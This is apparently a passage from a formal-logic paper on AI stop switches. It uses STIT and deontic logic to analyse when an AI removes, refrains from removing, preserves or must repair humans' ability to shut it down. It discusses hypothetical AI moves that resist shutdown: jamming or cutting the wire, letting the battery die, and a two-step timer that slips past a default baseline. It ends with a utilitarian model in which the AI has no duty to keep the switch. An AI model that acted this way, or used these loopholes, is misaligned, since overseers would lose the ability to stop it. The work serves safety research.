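Unlike the result about present ability, the impossibility of making others act depends on the independence of agents. Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, objects that STIT theorists adopt this condition without a convincing justification, although agents plainly get in each other's way. In *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (2021), he calls it "a technical requirement, easily avoided". In one of his examples, two agents are in a room and each can move to the next room, but they can't both move at once. The model contains three outcomes: one agent leaves, the other leaves,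 or both stay. Independence fails because there is no outcome in which both leave, and an agent who leaves sees to it that the other stays.

Adding detail to the model can often restore independence. If each agent chooses only whether to *try* the door, every combination of attempts is possible, and the model can record who gets through when both try. Sergot answers that people sometimes have good reason to treat a sequence of actions as simultaneous, and that independence is then unwanted.

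The defence of independence is that it concerns choosing, not succeeding. Broersen and Meyer (2014) write in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* that the condition means one agent's choice cannot impair other agents' capacity to make choices at the same time. It expresses freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action. An agent in the doorway can stop another from getting through without stopping them from choosing to try.

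In *Agents necessitating effects in Newtonian time and space*, Broersen adds a spatial version of this idea by separating an agent's *powers*, which do not depend on where it is, from *opportunities*, which depend on the place and are the same for everyone there. An agent needs both to bring something about. On this view, cutting the wire leaves people with the power to push a switch but takes away the opportunity to stop the AI by pushing it.

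Belnap and Perloff defend independence against an apparent counterexample. Porthos can use the musketeers' few coins to repay a debt, and Athos can use them to buy meals, but there isn't enough money for both. They reply that the two claims cannot both be true if "can" means a guarantee and the choices are strictly simultaneous. If Porthos can guarantee that the debt gets paid, Athos needs his cooperation to buy the meals. If Porthos chooses first, Athos's options depend on what he did, which independence allows. They think a real counterexample would have to be as strange as the quantum phenomenon in which distant events are each undetermined yet perfectly correlated.

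That reply is compatible with Sergot's complaint about convenient, coarse models, but his own examples show how such models can attribute outcomes to the wrong agent. Suppose a person might jump from a high building, the fall would be fatal, and an onlooker might scream, but only if the person jumps. If the model treats jumping and screaming as simultaneous, the person dies on every history where the onlooker screams and survives on some other history. The onlooker therefore sees to the death by screaming, according to the definition of the deliberative operator. Sergot recognises the problem and attributes it to STIT not modelling causal dependence between actions. A safety model without independence could make the same mistake. If a human operator raises an alarm only when the AI cuts the wire, the model would count the human as having disabled the switch by raising the alarm.

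To see what dropping independence would change for the ability to stop an AI, suppose that the AI can jam the switch at the very moment when the humans might press it. Belnap and Perloff picture simultaneous choices as a grid, with one agent picking the row and the other the column, and independence requires an outcome in every cell. Here one cell is empty:

| | Humans press | Humans do not press |
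|---|---|---|
| **AI does nothing** | stopped | keeps running |
| **AI jams the switch** | no such history | keeps running |

By jamming, the AI deliberately sees to it that the humans do not see to it that the AI stops, so [AI]ᵈ¬[H]Xs is true. Independence would rule this out, because a choice to press that guarantees a stop would be compatible with everything the AI could do. Dropping independence therefore lets the logic describe simultaneous blocking.

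The untimed formula [AI]ᵈ¬◇[H]φ is still a contradiction without independence, because the proof uses only the basic laws of □ and [AI], which Sergot keeps when he gives up independence. In the example, the humans press on only one history, and the AI stops on that history, so pressing guarantees a stop. ◇[H]Xs is therefore true on all three histories, which means the ability is settled even though the AI blocks its use on one of them by jamming the switch.

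The model also gives two results that a safety engineer should not want. First, the humans count as able to stop the AI, although the AI can block every press. Second, when the AI jams the switch, the humans count as deliberately seeing to it that the AI keeps running, because not pressing guarantees that result and pressing would have prevented it. The theorem that one agent cannot make another act then fails too, and the AI sees to it that the humans see to it that the AI keeps running.

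Independence seems the better assumption for this purpose, because it requires the modeller to fill in the empty cell by stating what happens if the humans press the switch while the AI jams it. The humans have the ability only if pressing works whatever the AI does.

The answer also affects L. Suppose that at m₀ the AI can install a jammer that overrides the switch. If independence holds, the humans lack the ability at the next moment on every history where the AI installs the jammer, so L is true on those histories even if the AI never turns it on. If the model leaves the cell empty, L is false on those histories, and installing the jammer does not count as taking away the ability.

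## Not removing, refraining and preserving as three different duties

An AI that leaves the stop switch alone, an AI that has no access to the switch and an AI that keeps the switch in repair have something in common: none of them deliberately sees to the loss L. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished several things that the negation of a sentence such as "she opens the door" might mean. Karpov (2022), in *How Many Ways are there Not to Act?*, rewrites von Wright's formulas in modern notation, reading the operator as the deliberative stit:

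- ¬[i]ᵈφ: agent i does not see to φ.
- ¬[i]ᵈφ ∧ ◇[i]ᵈφ: agent i could see to φ but does not.
- [i]ᵈ¬φ: agent i sees to it that φ is false.

With L in place of φ, each of these suggests a different duty for the AI.

### Two accounts of refraining

STIT logicians usually express refraining with a formula that is not on this list. To refrain from seeing to φ is to see to it that one does not see to φ:

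[i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈφ.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing*, many logicians accept this analysis, and the main alternative is von Wright's, which defines refraining as not doing something one is able to do, ¬[i]ᵈφ ∧ ◇[i]ᵈφ.

Both accounts are meant to separate refraining from merely not doing. The Ruhr-Universität Bochum lecture notes *Session 9* give the example of a student who can study or slack off while it rains. Whichever she does, she does not see to it that it rains, but it would be odd to say that she refrains from making it rain, since she could not do so if she wanted to. If studying would guarantee that she passes her exam and she slacks off instead, she does refrain from passing.

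The two accounts are equivalent for the deliberative operator, although one describes something the agent does and the other an opportunity the agent leaves unused. The proof relies on [i]ᵈφ having the same truth value on all histories within any one of i's choices. This holds because [i]φ depends only on which choice i makes, and whether φ is settled depends only on the moment.

1. Suppose [i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈφ is true at m/h. Whatever i's choice guarantees is true on h, so ¬[i]ᵈφ is true at m/h.
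2. By the negative condition, ¬[i]ᵈφ is false on some history through m. So [i]ᵈφ is true on that history, and ◇[i]ᵈφ is true at m/h. This proves one direction.
3. Now suppose ¬[i]ᵈφ and ◇[i]ᵈφ are both true at m/h. Since [i]ᵈφ does not vary within a choice, ¬[i]ᵈφ is true on every history in the choice i makes on h. So [i]¬[i]ᵈφ is true.
4. Since ◇[i]ᵈφ is true, ¬[i]ᵈφ is not settled. So [i]ᵈ¬[i]ᵈφ is true, which proves the other direction.

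With the plain operator, the formula for refraining, [i]¬[i]φ, no longer distinguishes refraining from merely not doing. If ¬[i]φ is true on one history, it is true throughout i's choice there, so [i]¬[i]φ is true as well. The converse is immediate, so the two formulas are equivalent, and the student counts as refraining from making it rain. Von Wright's account does not have this problem. The Ruhr-Universität Bochum notes prove that his formula, ¬[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]φ, is equivalent to the version with deliberative operators, because ¬[i]φ already requires a history on which φ is false.

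The notes also prove that an agent can deliberatively see to something exactly when it can refrain from it, a principle they call Aristotelian. If the AI can deliberatively see to L, then L is false on some history. On that history the AI is not seeing to L although it could, so it is refraining. Conversely, refraining from L implies that the AI can see to L. An AI can therefore refrain from taking the ability away if and only if it can take it away.

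### Refraining from refraining

Refraining is expressed by a negation inside the operator, but refraining from refraining is not always equivalent to doing. Belnap argued that for his achievement stit, leaving aside some very complicated circumstances, nobody can refrain from refraining from juggling sixteen balls without actually juggling them. The exception is what he called a *Busy Chooser*, an agent who makes infinitely many real choices in a finite stretch of time. *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) shows that wherever an agent has such a sequence of choices, neither doing nor refraining from refraining implies the other.

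For the deliberative operator, refraining from refraining from φ is equivalent to seeing to φ, so an AI that refrains from refraining from cutting the wire cuts it. Busy Choosers make no difference here, because everything happens at one moment. By the equivalence above, an agent who refrains from refraining from φ is able to refrain from φ and does not. Since it is able to refrain, it is also able to see to φ, and an agent with that ability who does not refrain sees to φ. Conversely, an agent who sees to φ is able to refrain from it and does not, so it refrains from refraining.

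### The three duties

The general ought ⊗ can now take three different contents:

- **Duty not to remove**, ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL. Ideally, the AI does not deliberately see to it that the humans lose the ability to stop it.
- **Duty to refrain**, ⊗[AI]ᵈ¬[AI]ᵈL. Ideally, the AI could take the ability away but does not.
- **Duty to preserve**, ⊗[AI]¬L. Ideally, the AI's choice guarantees that the humans will have the ability at the next moment, whatever anyone else does.

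The word "preserve" is slightly imprecise here. ¬L means that the humans will be able to stop the AI, whether or not they already can, so the duty also covers repairing a broken switch. The duty uses the plain operator because [AI]ᵈ¬L would be false if the humans would have this ability whatever the AI did. A duty to make [AI]ᵈ¬L true would therefore require the switch to be in some danger.

An AI that fulfils the duty to preserve also fulfils the duty not to remove. If [AI]¬L is true at m/h, then L is false there, since h belongs to the AI's choice. [AI]ᵈL requires L to be true there, so ¬[AI]ᵈL is true. This holds for every history in every model, and therefore in every ideal situation, so the duty to preserve implies the duty not to remove. The duty to refrain also implies the duty not to remove, because an agent who refrains from something does not do it.

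### When the AI skips maintenance

Neither implication can be reversed. To see why the duty to preserve is stronger than the duty not to remove, suppose that the stop switch runs on a battery that will die unless someone replaces it. At m₀ the AI now has three options: keep the wire and replace the battery, keep the wire but not replace the battery, or cut the wire. At the same moment, a contractor decides whether to service the switch, which includes replacing the battery. The table shows whether the humans will be able to stop the AI at the next moment.

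| | Contractor services the switch | Contractor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the wire and maintains the switch** | able | able |
| **AI skips maintenance** | able | unable |
| **AI cuts the wire** | unable | unable |

The top row corresponds to h₁ to h₄ of the original example and the bottom row to h₅ and h₆, with each history now split by what the contractor does. The middle row is new. Each cell still contains histories with good and bad specifications, but that difference doesn't matter here. The contractor is one of the humans, so the contractor's choice is part of group H's choice.

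Skipping maintenance guarantees neither L nor ¬L, because L is true in one cell of the middle row and false in the other. So both [AI]ᵈL and [AI]¬L are false on every history in that row. The next table shows which options fulfil which duty.

| AI's option | Not to remove: ¬[AI]ᵈL | To refrain: [AI]ᵈ¬[AI]ᵈL | To preserve: [AI]¬L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the wire and maintains the switch | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |
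| Skips maintenance | fulfilled | fulfilled | violated |
| Cuts the wire | violated | violated | violated |

An AI that skips maintenance violates the duty to preserve even if the contractor comes and the switch works, because the duty concerns what the AI's choice guarantees, and skipping leaves the result to the contractor. The AI still fulfils the duty not to remove, even if the contractor doesn't come and the switch fails, because skipping doesn't guarantee the failure. If there were no contractor, skipping would guarantee the loss, which raises the separate question of when an omission counts as removal.

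An AI that skips maintenance counts as "refraining" from taking the ability away only because it could have cut the wire and did not, which may seem strange. Karpov similarly complains that the STIT tradition, by using one formula for refraining, makes agents refrain from everything they could do and are not doing. He wants to separate at least three attitudes an agent can take to an outcome. For example, a person can decide to go to the beach, decide not to go, or let others decide whether to take him along. Skipping maintenance is like the third. The formula for refraining does not distinguish it from maintaining the switch, but [AI]¬L does.

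The duty to preserve can be very demanding, because the AI's choice has to prevent the loss whatever everyone else does, including the people the duty is supposed to protect. Suppose someone could smash the switch just as the AI replaces the battery. Then replacing the battery does not guarantee ¬L, and none of the AI's options makes [AI]¬L true. The AI could fulfil the duty only if something kept people away from their own switch. The duty not to remove does not have this problem, because if people smash the switch themselves, the AI has not seen to the loss.

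### Refraining requires the power to interfere

In the second table, the columns for not removing and refraining are identical. They differ once the AI loses the option of cutting the wire. Suppose an engineer runs the wire through a steel pipe that the AI cannot open, so that its only options are to maintain the switch and to skip maintenance. Neither guarantees L, so the AI cannot take the ability away, and ◇[AI]ᵈL is false. Whatever it does, it fulfils the duty not to remove. But it cannot refrain, because by the equivalence proved above, refraining requires an option that guarantees L.

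| AI's option, with the wire in a steel pipe | Not to remove | To refrain | To preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains the switch | fulfilled | not fulfilled | fulfilled |
| Skips maintenance | fulfilled | not fulfilled | violated |

Maintaining the switch now fulfils the duty to preserve without fulfilling the duty to refrain. The earlier table showed the reverse with skipped maintenance. So neither duty is stronger than the other, although both are stronger than the duty not to remove.

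This makes refraining an awkward duty to give an AI. Van Berkel and Lyon treat two conditions as optional: that at least one ideal situation exists, and that all ideal situations lie within the present moment. If both hold, the duty to refrain implies ◇[AI]ᵈL, so an AI can have the duty only while it has the power to disable the switch. The engineer who installs the steel pipe therefore ends the duty, which seems harmless. If ideal situations can lie outside the present moment, the duty would mean that in an ideal situation the AI has the power to disable the switch and does not use it. This is worse, because a safety engineer would prefer that the AI not have the power.

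Refraining may be what deserves credit, since an AI that lacks the opportunity to interfere hasn't shown how it behaves when it has one. That is a good reason to test an AI in situations where it could interfere, but not to make the opportunity part of the duty, because the duty not to remove demands just as much whenever the opportunity exists. If all ideal situations lie within the present moment and the AI is able to take the ability away, then it is able to do so in each of them. Not removing and refraining are then the same thing in every ideal situation, so ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL is equivalent to ⊗[AI]ᵈ¬[AI]ᵈL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point informally. If the only things one can be obliged not to do are those one avoids by doing something else, then being obliged not to do them is the same as being obliged to refrain from them.

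Belnap would have objected to the duty not to remove for a different reason. He held that a sentence can follow an "ought" only if it can be paraphrased with "sees to it that", and the negation of an action sentence usually can't be. As he put it, you did not see to it that the sickle moon hung high last night, but there is no way in which you saw to this "failure". On this view, ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL is badly formed, and the nearest acceptable formula expresses the duty to refrain.

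There are two answers to Belnap's demand that an action follow the ought operator. Van Berkel and Lyon reject it for their operator, because they read ⊗φ as "it ought to be the case for the agent that φ" and distinguish this from "the agent ought to see to it that φ". The other answer accepts the demand and meets it with the plain operator [AI]. Since [AI]ᵈL does not vary within a choice, ¬[AI]ᵈL is equivalent to [AI]¬[AI]ᵈL. The duty not to remove is therefore equivalent to ⊗[AI]¬[AI]ᵈL, in which the AI does see to something. Belnap would probably find this too easy, because with the plain operator you also see to it that you did not hang the moon. But a prohibition should cover even an agent that has no chance to violate it, and the plain operator allows this.

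### Having no obligation to disable the switch

All three duties place the "not" after the ought. Moving it to the front gives

¬⊗[AI]ᵈL,

which means only that the AI has no obligation to take the ability away. Van Berkel and Lyon have a second operator, ⊖, for what is true in at least one ideal situation. In these terms, ¬⊗[AI]ᵈL is equivalent to ⊖¬[AI]ᵈL: in *some* ideal situation, the AI leaves the ability in place. The duty not to remove requires this of *every* ideal situation.

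Suppose an AI's rules do not mention the stop switch, and keeping the wire, skipping maintenance and cutting the wire are all ideal under those rules. The AI has no obligation to cut the wire, because it keeps the wire in some ideal situations. But it cuts the wire in others, so it has none of the three duties either.

As long as at least one situation is ideal, the duty not to remove an ability implies that the AI has no obligation to remove it, since the AI cannot both remove the ability and not remove it in the same situation. Ordinary English makes it easy to confuse the two. "The AI is not supposed to disable the switch" normally expresses a prohibition, even though the "not" comes before "supposed". "The AI is not required to disable the switch" expresses only the absence of an obligation.

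### Permission to ensure and permission to leave open

The difference between guaranteeing an outcome and leaving it open also applies to rules about what an AI *may* do. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, introduces it with the example of a factory that discharges a pollutant into a river. A smaller factory upstream may discharge up to 60 grams of it a day, and the fish die if the daily total exceeds 100 grams. If the large factory discharges at most 40 grams, the fish survive whatever the smaller factory does, so its action *ensures* their survival. If it discharges 60 grams, they survive only if the smaller factory discharges no more than 40, so this action only *admits of* their survival. In general, an action admits of an outcome if it does not ensure the opposite.

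Suppose the city permits the factory to discharge any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". Shi points out that this could permit every amount that ensures the fish's survival, up to 40 grams, or every amount that leaves its survival possible, up to 100 grams. The rule "the AI may do anything as long as the humans can still stop it" is ambiguous in the same way. Maintaining the switch ensures that the humans will be able to stop the AI, skipping maintenance leaves this possible, and cutting the wire rules it out. So the AI may skip maintenance on the second reading but not on the first.

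Shi combines this distinction with an older one between strong and weak permission, which gives four forms:

| | To ensure φ | To admit of φ |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong permission** | every action that ensures φ is permitted | every action that admits of φ is permitted |
| **Weak permission** | some permitted action ensures φ | some permitted action admits of φ |

The city's regulation seems to grant strong permissions, but these do not forbid anything. If every action that ensures the fish's survival is permitted, other actions might be permitted too. To forbid skipping maintenance or cutting the wire, one has to *deny* a permission, and weak permissions are the useful kind to deny.

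Shi translates each form into STIT with a marker for permitted actions, which shows how the permissions relate to the duties. Assume that the ideal situations at a moment are exactly the histories on which the AI takes a permitted action. If the AI has no weak permission to *ensure* the loss, no permitted action guarantees L. This is the duty not to remove, provided the loss is not already settled. If the AI has no weak permission to *admit of* the loss, every permitted action guarantees ¬L, which is the duty to preserve. The duty not to remove needs its proviso because Shi's "ensure", like the plain operator, covers what is already settled. Once an AI's wire is cut for good, all its actions ensure the loss in this sense, and since Shi requires every agent to have at least one permitted action, the AI has a weak permission to ensure the loss.

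Weak permissions also show how other rules can leave an AI without a permitted way to preserve the ability. In Shi's example, a contract obliges the factory to discharge at least 50 grams a day. The factory then has no permitted action that ensures the fish survive, but it still has one that leaves their survival possible. Similarly, a company might allow only certified staff to open the box that contains the stop switch, a sensible precaution if it does not trust its AI. The AI is then not permitted to replace the battery itself. The best it can do within the rules is leave the switch to the contractor, so it can fulfil the duty not to remove but not the duty to preserve.

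Shi proves that none of the four permissions is definable from the other three when there are at least two agents, or when a single agent's action can have several results. When there is one agent and each action has only one result, ensuring and admitting are the same. The duties not to remove and to preserve are then also the same, as long as the loss is avoidable, because every option guarantees either the loss or its absence. In a simulation where a script always replaces the battery, for example, skipping maintenance guarantees that the switch survives, so testers cannot tell an AI that looks after the switch from one that relies on someone else to do so.

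## Whether failing to help counts as taking an ability away

If nobody else can replace the battery in a stop switch, an AI that skips maintenance deliberately sees to the loss L, just as an AI that cuts the wire does. The formula [AI]ᵈL is true in both cases, so it does not distinguish acts from omissions.

This matters most when there has never been a switch. Suppose an AI went into service without one, and only the AI could build one by the next moment.

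1. If the AI does not build the switch, the humans will be unable to stop it at the next moment, whatever anyone else does. So [AI]L is true.
2. If the AI builds the switch, they will be able to stop it. So L is false on some history, which means that it was not settled.
3. [AI]ᵈL is therefore true whenever the AI declines to build the switch.

If the ideal situations lie within the present moment, the duty not to remove the ability, ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL, requires the AI to give people an ability they never had. If the humans could also build a switch, the AI would leave the outcome to them by declining to build one, and the duty would not require it to help.

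The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* distinguishes guaranteeing a harm from doing it. The only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by not watering it. A poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals kills him, even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing. Labelling each choice as an action or an inaction may not separate doing harm from allowing it. In Philippa Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor lets a child starve by phoning her attorney to cancel a payment. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases.

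### Three baselines for a loss

Calling something a loss means comparing it with a baseline. The formulas below are new, but they use only the operators already introduced and two extra letters. Let w stand for the claim that the humans now have a working means of stopping the AI, and let d be true on exactly the histories where the AI performs one designated default act.

- **Alternatives baseline**, [AI]ᵈL. The AI's choice guarantees L, and L was avoidable.
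- **Present baseline**, w ∧ [AI]ᵈL. In addition, the humans have a working means of stopping the AI now.
- **Default baseline**, [AI]L ∧ ◇(d ∧ ¬L). The AI's choice guarantees L, and the default act does not.

Whatever counts as removal under the present or default baseline also counts under the alternatives baseline, because the present and default formulas both require L to be false on some history.

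The letter w describes equipment because ◇[H]Xs is false at m₀ in the wire example, even though the switch works. Letting the humans press at m₀ would cause a different problem. By the independence of agents, they might press just as the AI cuts the wire. The AI would then be stopped permanently, which makes ◇[H]Xs true at the next moment, so cutting the wire would no longer guarantee L. A modeller can avoid this weakness of L by having the AI act and the humans press at alternate moments, as in the wire example.

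### Five cases

In each of the following cases, the AI's choice guarantees L although another choice might have avoided it. The default act is inaction.

| What the AI does | Working switch now? | Possible next if the AI does nothing? | Alternatives baseline | Present baseline | Default baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the wire | yes | yes | removal | removal | removal |
| Declines to build a first switch | no | no | removal | not removal | not removal |
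| Blocks humans from installing one | no | yes | removal | not removal | removal |
| Lets the battery run down | yes | no | removal | removal | not removal |
| Refuses to repair a wire already cut | no | no | removal | not removal | not removal |

The second column determines the result under the present baseline, and the third column determines the result under the default baseline.

In the blocked installation case, the AI locks out a crew that might have fitted a switch. The humans don't have the ability yet, so the AI takes nothing away under the present baseline. But the crew might have finished if the AI had done nothing, so locking them out counts as removal under the default baseline. In the battery case, the humans have a working switch that will fail if the AI does nothing, so doing nothing counts as removal under the present baseline but not under the default baseline.

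Declining to build a switch and refusing to repair one have the same result in every column. Many people would judge the refusal more harshly, at least if the AI had cut the wire itself, but none of the three formulas contains anything about the past.

### What each baseline gets wrong

Researchers who penalise AI systems for side effects also have to choose a baseline for measuring those effects. One candidate is the state of the world when the agent was first switched on. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, rejects it because of an *interference problem*, in which the agent gains an incentive to undo changes that other people make.

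A duty based on the alternatives baseline or the present baseline can also require the AI to interfere. Suppose that the humans have decided to retire an old switch, and a machine will dismantle it before the next moment unless the AI intervenes. It is too late for the humans to change their minds. Standing by is removal under the alternatives baseline because the AI guarantees L when it could have avoided it, and under the present baseline because the switch still works now. A duty based on either baseline would therefore require the AI to overrule the humans' decision about their own switch. With inaction as the default, standing by is not removal.

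Using inaction as the default resembles a test proposed by the philosopher Alan Donagan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test is that an agent merely allows a result if it would have occurred had the agent not intervened in the course of nature. Frances Howard-Snyder objects to a closely related test with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same, so the test implies that Franz merely allowed the death. Using inaction as the default has the same flaw. If the battery is about to die and only the AI could replace it, inaction guarantees L, so even cutting the wire at that moment does not count as removal under this default.

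An AI could also get around the default baseline with a timer. At one turn, it sets the timer to cut the wire during its next turn. The humans can still press the switch in between, so L is false when the AI sets the timer. At its next turn, the AI can cancel the timer or do nothing. Doing nothing guarantees L but is the default, so neither step is removal, although together they disable the switch. Under the other two baselines, failing to cancel the timer is removal.

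Neglect is another case. Carey and Everitt discuss *utility indifference*, a proposal that compensates an agent for receiving a shutdown instruction so that it has no reason to influence the instruction. They note that such an agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment used only during shutdown. It might well let the equipment's battery run down, which would not count as removal if the default is inaction.

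The moral case for excusing neglect rests partly on what people may keep for themselves, and that part may not cover an AI. Fiona Woollard, for example, argues that our bodies and belongings are genuinely ours only if we are sometimes permitted to allow harm. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Frances Kamm thinks that reasons based on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to machines without subjective experience. Reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines and people alike. An AI without experiences would then have the usual reason not to cut the wire, but might lack one of the usual excuses for letting the battery die. The better argument for a narrow baseline seems to be that people may not want an AI to intervene uninvited, as when they retire their own switch.

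### How one violation can end the duty

Suppose an AI has a duty not to remove the ability, where removal is defined by the present baseline, and it cuts the wire anyway. At its next turn, w is false, so nothing it does counts as removal. It may refuse to repair the wire, and may even keep a repair crew out of the building. The obligation is still true, but after this one violation it forbids nothing until somebody restores the switch.

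Under the default baseline, the result depends on whether anyone else can repair the wire. If a crew might repair it, the AI's inaction leaves the repair possible, and keeping the crew out is a second violation. If only the AI can repair it, inaction guarantees L, and no further choice is a violation.

The alternatives baseline avoids this as long as the AI can complete the repair by the next moment, because refusing then guarantees an avoidable loss. If the repair takes longer, it is settled that the humans will lack the ability at the next moment, so L is unavoidable and refusing even to begin does not count as removal under any of the three baselines.

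### A separate duty to repair

These gaps are a reason to state repair as a separate duty. Soares and colleagues already distinguish it from preserving the ability to shut the system down. If "preserve" covered every avoidable loss, as it would under the alternatives baseline, much of their item on repair would be redundant.

Deontic logicians call a duty that arises from the violation of another duty *contrary-to-duty*. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel 2023), which uses STIT, covers the limits of reasoning about such duties over time, among other subjects. For the stop switch, the duty might be that once the AI has deliberately seen to L, it ought to see to ¬L at each later turn until the humans have a working switch again.

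Rong and Ding illustrate their "until" operator with a borrower who must pay interest every year until repaying the principal. Their formula U(φ, ψ) is true if ψ holds now or at some future time and φ holds at every moment before then. This is slightly too strong for repair. If ψ means that the switch works again, the formula implies that somebody eventually repairs it. If nobody ever did, the formula would be false, even though the AI should still have the duty and be violating it. A weaker version, U(φ, ψ) ∨ Gφ, where G means "now and always in the future", allows the duty to continue forever if the repair never comes. For repairs that take several moments, φ would have to require progress on the repair instead of immediate success. Rong and Ding point out that a fixed deadline can be written as a string of Xs.

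One way to require an AI to repair only what it broke is to compare the present with what would have happened if the AI had never acted. Refusing to repair the wire would then count as a loss if the AI had cut it, because the humans would otherwise have had a working switch, but not if a storm had cut it. This comparison needs histories that branched off before the present moment, which □ and ◇ do not cover.

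The same baseline has the bad consequence of letting an AI undo help it has already given. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that rescues a vase, collects the reward and then disposes of the vase anyway, because without the agent there would have been no vase left. By the same logic, an AI could build a stop switch on request and then dismantle it. Under all three baselines in the table, this counts as removal, since the switch works now and would survive if the AI did nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) accordingly distinguishes effects that an agent should undo from those it should not.

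Some philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan, would be more lenient about withdrawing help. McMahan considers cases where an agent removes a barrier that protects someone from harm, and a stop switch is such a barrier. On his view, the agent merely allows the harm if they provided the barrier and it either needs their continued support or is not yet operative. An AI that cut a wire humans had installed would therefore be doing harm. But an AI that had built the switch could dismantle it before anyone pressed it, and arguably would merely be allowing whatever followed. This seems the wrong rule for a safety device, because people rely on the device no matter who built it.

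Intuitively, a duty to repair is stronger than an ordinary duty to help but weaker than the duty not to harm. Nathan Hanna gives the example of a woman who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it. She must warn him even if she could save five other people from drowning instead. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. Similarly, an AI that has cut a wire should repair it before doing other useful work, but it should not take parts from another group's stop switch to do so. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's view that this middle position is hard to justify. Arguments that the duty is stronger than a duty to help tend to make it as strong as the duty not to harm, and arguments that it is weaker than the duty not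 to harm tend to make it no stronger than a duty to help.

### Choosing a default for an AI already in service

Inaction is the obvious default for an AI that has not started work, but it's unclear what inaction means for one already in service. Suppose the AI manages a building's power supply, including the supply to its own stop switch. If inaction means halting all its processes, the switch loses power, so the default guarantees L. Then nothing the AI does counts as removal, not even cutting the wire.

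Side-effects research has the same difficulty. Many of its methods use a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so an agent is never penalized for not acting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts this as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage if the agent is responsible for a battery. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests a better default than inaction, such as following the road, but concedes that it's hard to define one that works for every task.

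Bennett's account of doing and allowing doesn't rely on a default. It says an agent's conduct makes a positive contribution to a result if most of the ways the agent could have behaved would not have led to it. In STIT, one might count how many of the AI's choices guarantee L, but the count depends on how finely the modeller divides the choices. If the AI can either keep the wire or cut it, one of its two choices guarantees L. If the model lists cutting the wire in three different places as separate choices, three of the four guarantee L, and cutting the wire now looks like allowing.

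A more promising default is for the AI to carry on with the tasks people have assigned to it. If these include replacing the battery, letting it run down counts as removal, and so does cutting the wire. If they don't include building new switches, declining to build one is not removal. The person who assigns the tasks then decides how much help the duty requires. A mistake in the assignment can also excuse a loss, for instance if the tasks include a routine software update that would disable the switch. The AI must not be able to change its own tasks. Otherwise it could drop battery replacement at one turn and let the battery run down at the next, and neither step would count as removal.

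## What utilitarian oughts say about disabling a stop switch

With the operator ⊗, a model specifies directly which situations are ideal for the AI. The AI is forbidden to disable its stop switch if it doesn't do so in any ideal situation. In a 2001 book, John Horty instead assigned each possible future a number for its value and defined what an agent ought to do in terms of these numbers. Whether an AI ought to leave its stop switch alone then depends on how much good or harm could follow.

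### Why the best outcome does not settle what to do

The simplest way to derive duties from values is to look only at the best futures. On this approach, it ought to be that an agent does something if the agent does it on every history with the highest value. Bartha's (2002) review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* explains why Horty rejected this as an account of what agents ought to *do*. Suppose you can bet $5 on a coin toss, double or nothing, or keep your $5. In the best outcome you bet and end up with $10, so it ought to be that you bet. Yet most people would say you have no obligation to bet. Bartha also finds it strange that the conclusion does not depend on the odds.

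You can choose to bet but not to bet and win, so Horty separated what ought to be the case from what an agent ought to do. He based the second on comparing the agent's choices rather than comparing histories.

### How the dominance ought works

The comparison takes five steps.

1. Every history h has a value, Value(h), which measures how good that history is overall and not how good it is for one agent.
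2. A *state* is one combination of choices that all the other agents make at the same moment. At m₀ the AI faces two states, a good specification and a bad one. By the independence of agents, each of the AI's choices is compatible with each state.
3. Within a state, choice K′ is at least as good as choice K if every history that K′ leaves open there has at least as high a value as every history that K leaves open there. If this holds in every state, K′ *weakly dominates* K.
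4. K′ *dominates* K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
5. A choice is *undominated* if no other available choice dominates it. If the agent has finitely many choices, ⊙[i]φ ("agent i ought to see to it that φ") is true when every undominated choice guarantees φ.

If another person secretly sets the coin to heads or tails while you decide, betting is better in one state and keeping your money is better in the other. Neither choice dominates, so you have no duty to bet or to keep your money.

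The fifth step fails when an agent has infinitely many choices and none is undominated. Suppose an agent may name any whole number, and the outcome is worth as much as the number. For every number there is a better one, so "every undominated choice guarantees φ" would be true for any φ at all. Horty's full condition avoids this. ⊙[i]φ is true at m/h if, for every choice K at m that does not guarantee φ, there is a choice K′ such that

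- K′ dominates K and guarantees φ, and
- every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees φ.

The agent then ought to name a number above 1,000 but has no duty to name any particular number. The short version is enough for an AI that can only keep or cut a wire.

### Values for the six histories

Suppose that completing a good task is worth 10, completing a bad one is worth −10, and stopping the AI before it completes either is worth 0.

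| | Good specification | Bad specification |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the wire, humans press** | 0 (h₁) | 0 (h₃) |
| **AI keeps the wire, humans do not press** | 10 (h₂) | −10 (h₄) |
| **AI cuts the wire** | 10 (h₅) | −10 (h₆) |

With a good specification, cutting gives 10 and keeping gives 10 or 0, so cutting is at least as good. With a bad one, cutting gives −10 and keeping gives −10 or 0, so keeping is at least as good. Since neither choice dominates the other, ⊙[AI]φ is true only if φ is true on all six histories. Neither L nor ¬L is true on all six, so the AI has no duty to take away the humans' ability to stop it and no duty to leave it in place.

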